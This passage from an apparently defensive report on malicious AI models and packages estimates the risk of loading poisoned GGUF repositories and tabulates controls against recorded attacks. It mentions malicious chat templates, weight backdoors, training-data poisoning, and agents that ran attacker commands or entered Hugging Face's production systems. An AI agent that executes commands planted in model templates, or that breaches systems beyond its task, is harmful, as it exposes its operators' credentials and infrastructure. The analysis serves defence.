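| Assumed rate | Where it comes from | Chance in a year of 500 loads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 655,000 | The same five, as a share of all public model repositories | 0.08% |
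| 1 in 45,262 | The same five, as a share of GGUF repositories | 1.1% |
| 1 in 7,800 | Malicious models in the 2024 MalHug search, including proofs of concept | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | A pessimistic assumption | 39% |

The first two rows count the same five repositories and differ only in the denominator. The second row is more relevant to a team that loads GGUF files, because Düzgün's scan could not have found most attacks in other formats.

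Even that rate assumes the scan found every malicious GGUF file. If it found only a tenth of them, the yearly chance would be 10.5%. The rate also assumes 26 November was a typical day, although Mir2k's templates had turned malicious only that day. A team that reloads its models by name every night is more exposed, because a clean repository can become malicious after the first load.

The loads are not independent either. The five repositories came from two accounts, and ARTEX published 13 in a day. An employee who likes one model from such an account may well try another. A team is therefore more likely to load several malicious models or none, and less likely to load exactly one.

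The least realistic assumption is that the team chooses models at random. Suppose that accounts without a track record publish a tenth of all GGUF repositories, including the five malicious ones. About one in 4,526 of those accounts' repositories would then be malicious. A team that takes all 500 of its models from these accounts has a 10.5% chance of loading a malicious one in a year. A team that takes 25 from them and the other 475 from established publishers has a 0.55% chance, about a twentieth as high.

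Models from established publishers still carry some risk, because attackers can steal the publishers' accounts, poison their training data or break into the hub.

The payload in a malicious repository does not always run after a team loads the model. Mir2k's malware, for example, worked only on Windows and only if the user ran the printed command. If c is the chance that the payload runs after loading, and L is the resulting loss, the expected yearly loss is about n × p × c × L.

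The team can use this formula without knowing p, by asking how high p would have to be to change a decision. Suppose isolation costs $20,000 a year and would save $1 million whenever a payload ran, and that half the malicious models the team loaded would run theirs. Isolation pays for itself if p is above

20,000 ÷ (500 × 0.5 × 1,000,000) = 1 in 12,500.

Isolation would be worth buying at the 2024 rate, but at a rate of one in 45,262 it would save only about $5,500 a year. It would also limit damage from malicious packages, which have many more confirmed victims than malicious models. That added benefit may make isolation worthwhile even if malicious models are very rare.

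### Which controls would have stopped which attacks

The recorded attacks can also guide the choice of controls. The table assumes that each control was in place before the attack and used properly. Its last two rows are for operators of build systems and hubs, because no precaution by users could have prevented the July 2026 breach.

| Control | Recorded attacks it would have stopped or limited | What it would have missed |
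|---|---|---|
| Exact package versions, checked by hash | torchtriton, Ultralytics and both LiteLLM attacks, if the recorded version was clean | A malicious version that someone chose when installing or upgrading |
| Three-day wait before installing new packages | Ultralytics and the PyPI releases in both LiteLLM attacks | The last days of the torchtriton attack, and LiteLLM's infected Docker images |
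| Comparing build records with the project's real address | LiteLLM's Docker images in October 2026 | The first two malicious Ultralytics releases, which came from the project's own build |
| Loading models only from approved accounts | The fake Qwen2 model, the fake Privacy Filter, ARTEX's repositories, and the models from Mir2k and timdedid | A stolen account, or a backdoor that the publisher does not know about |
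| Requiring the expected maker's signature on the whole release | The fake Qwen2 model and fake Privacy Filter, if users knew to expect signatures from Alibaba and OpenAI | LiteLLM in October 2026, when the project's own system signed the malware |
| PyTorch's restricted loader, with remote code refused | Most of ARTEX's methods, and the fake Qwen2 model if its payload was in a pickle | The fake Privacy Filter's script, and the templates from Mir2k and timdedid |
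| Inspecting chat templates and any data after the weights | The models from Mir2k and timdedid | The fake Privacy Filter's script, and backdoors in the weights |
| Refusing to let agents run commands without approval | The models from timdedid | Mir2k's models, which asked the user to run the command |
| Loading models on a machine without passwords and with few outgoing connections | Credential theft by ARTEX's payload, if the machine could not write to Hugging Face | Theft from LiteLLM gateways, which need passwords to work |
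| Narrow permissions for build steps and service accounts | The theft of LiteLLM's publishing passwords in March 2026, and much of the spread inside Hugging Face in July | The first code that ran on Hugging Face's worker |
| Checking file paths and refusing templates in dataset configurations | The agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 | Entry through a flaw that nobody had thought to check for |
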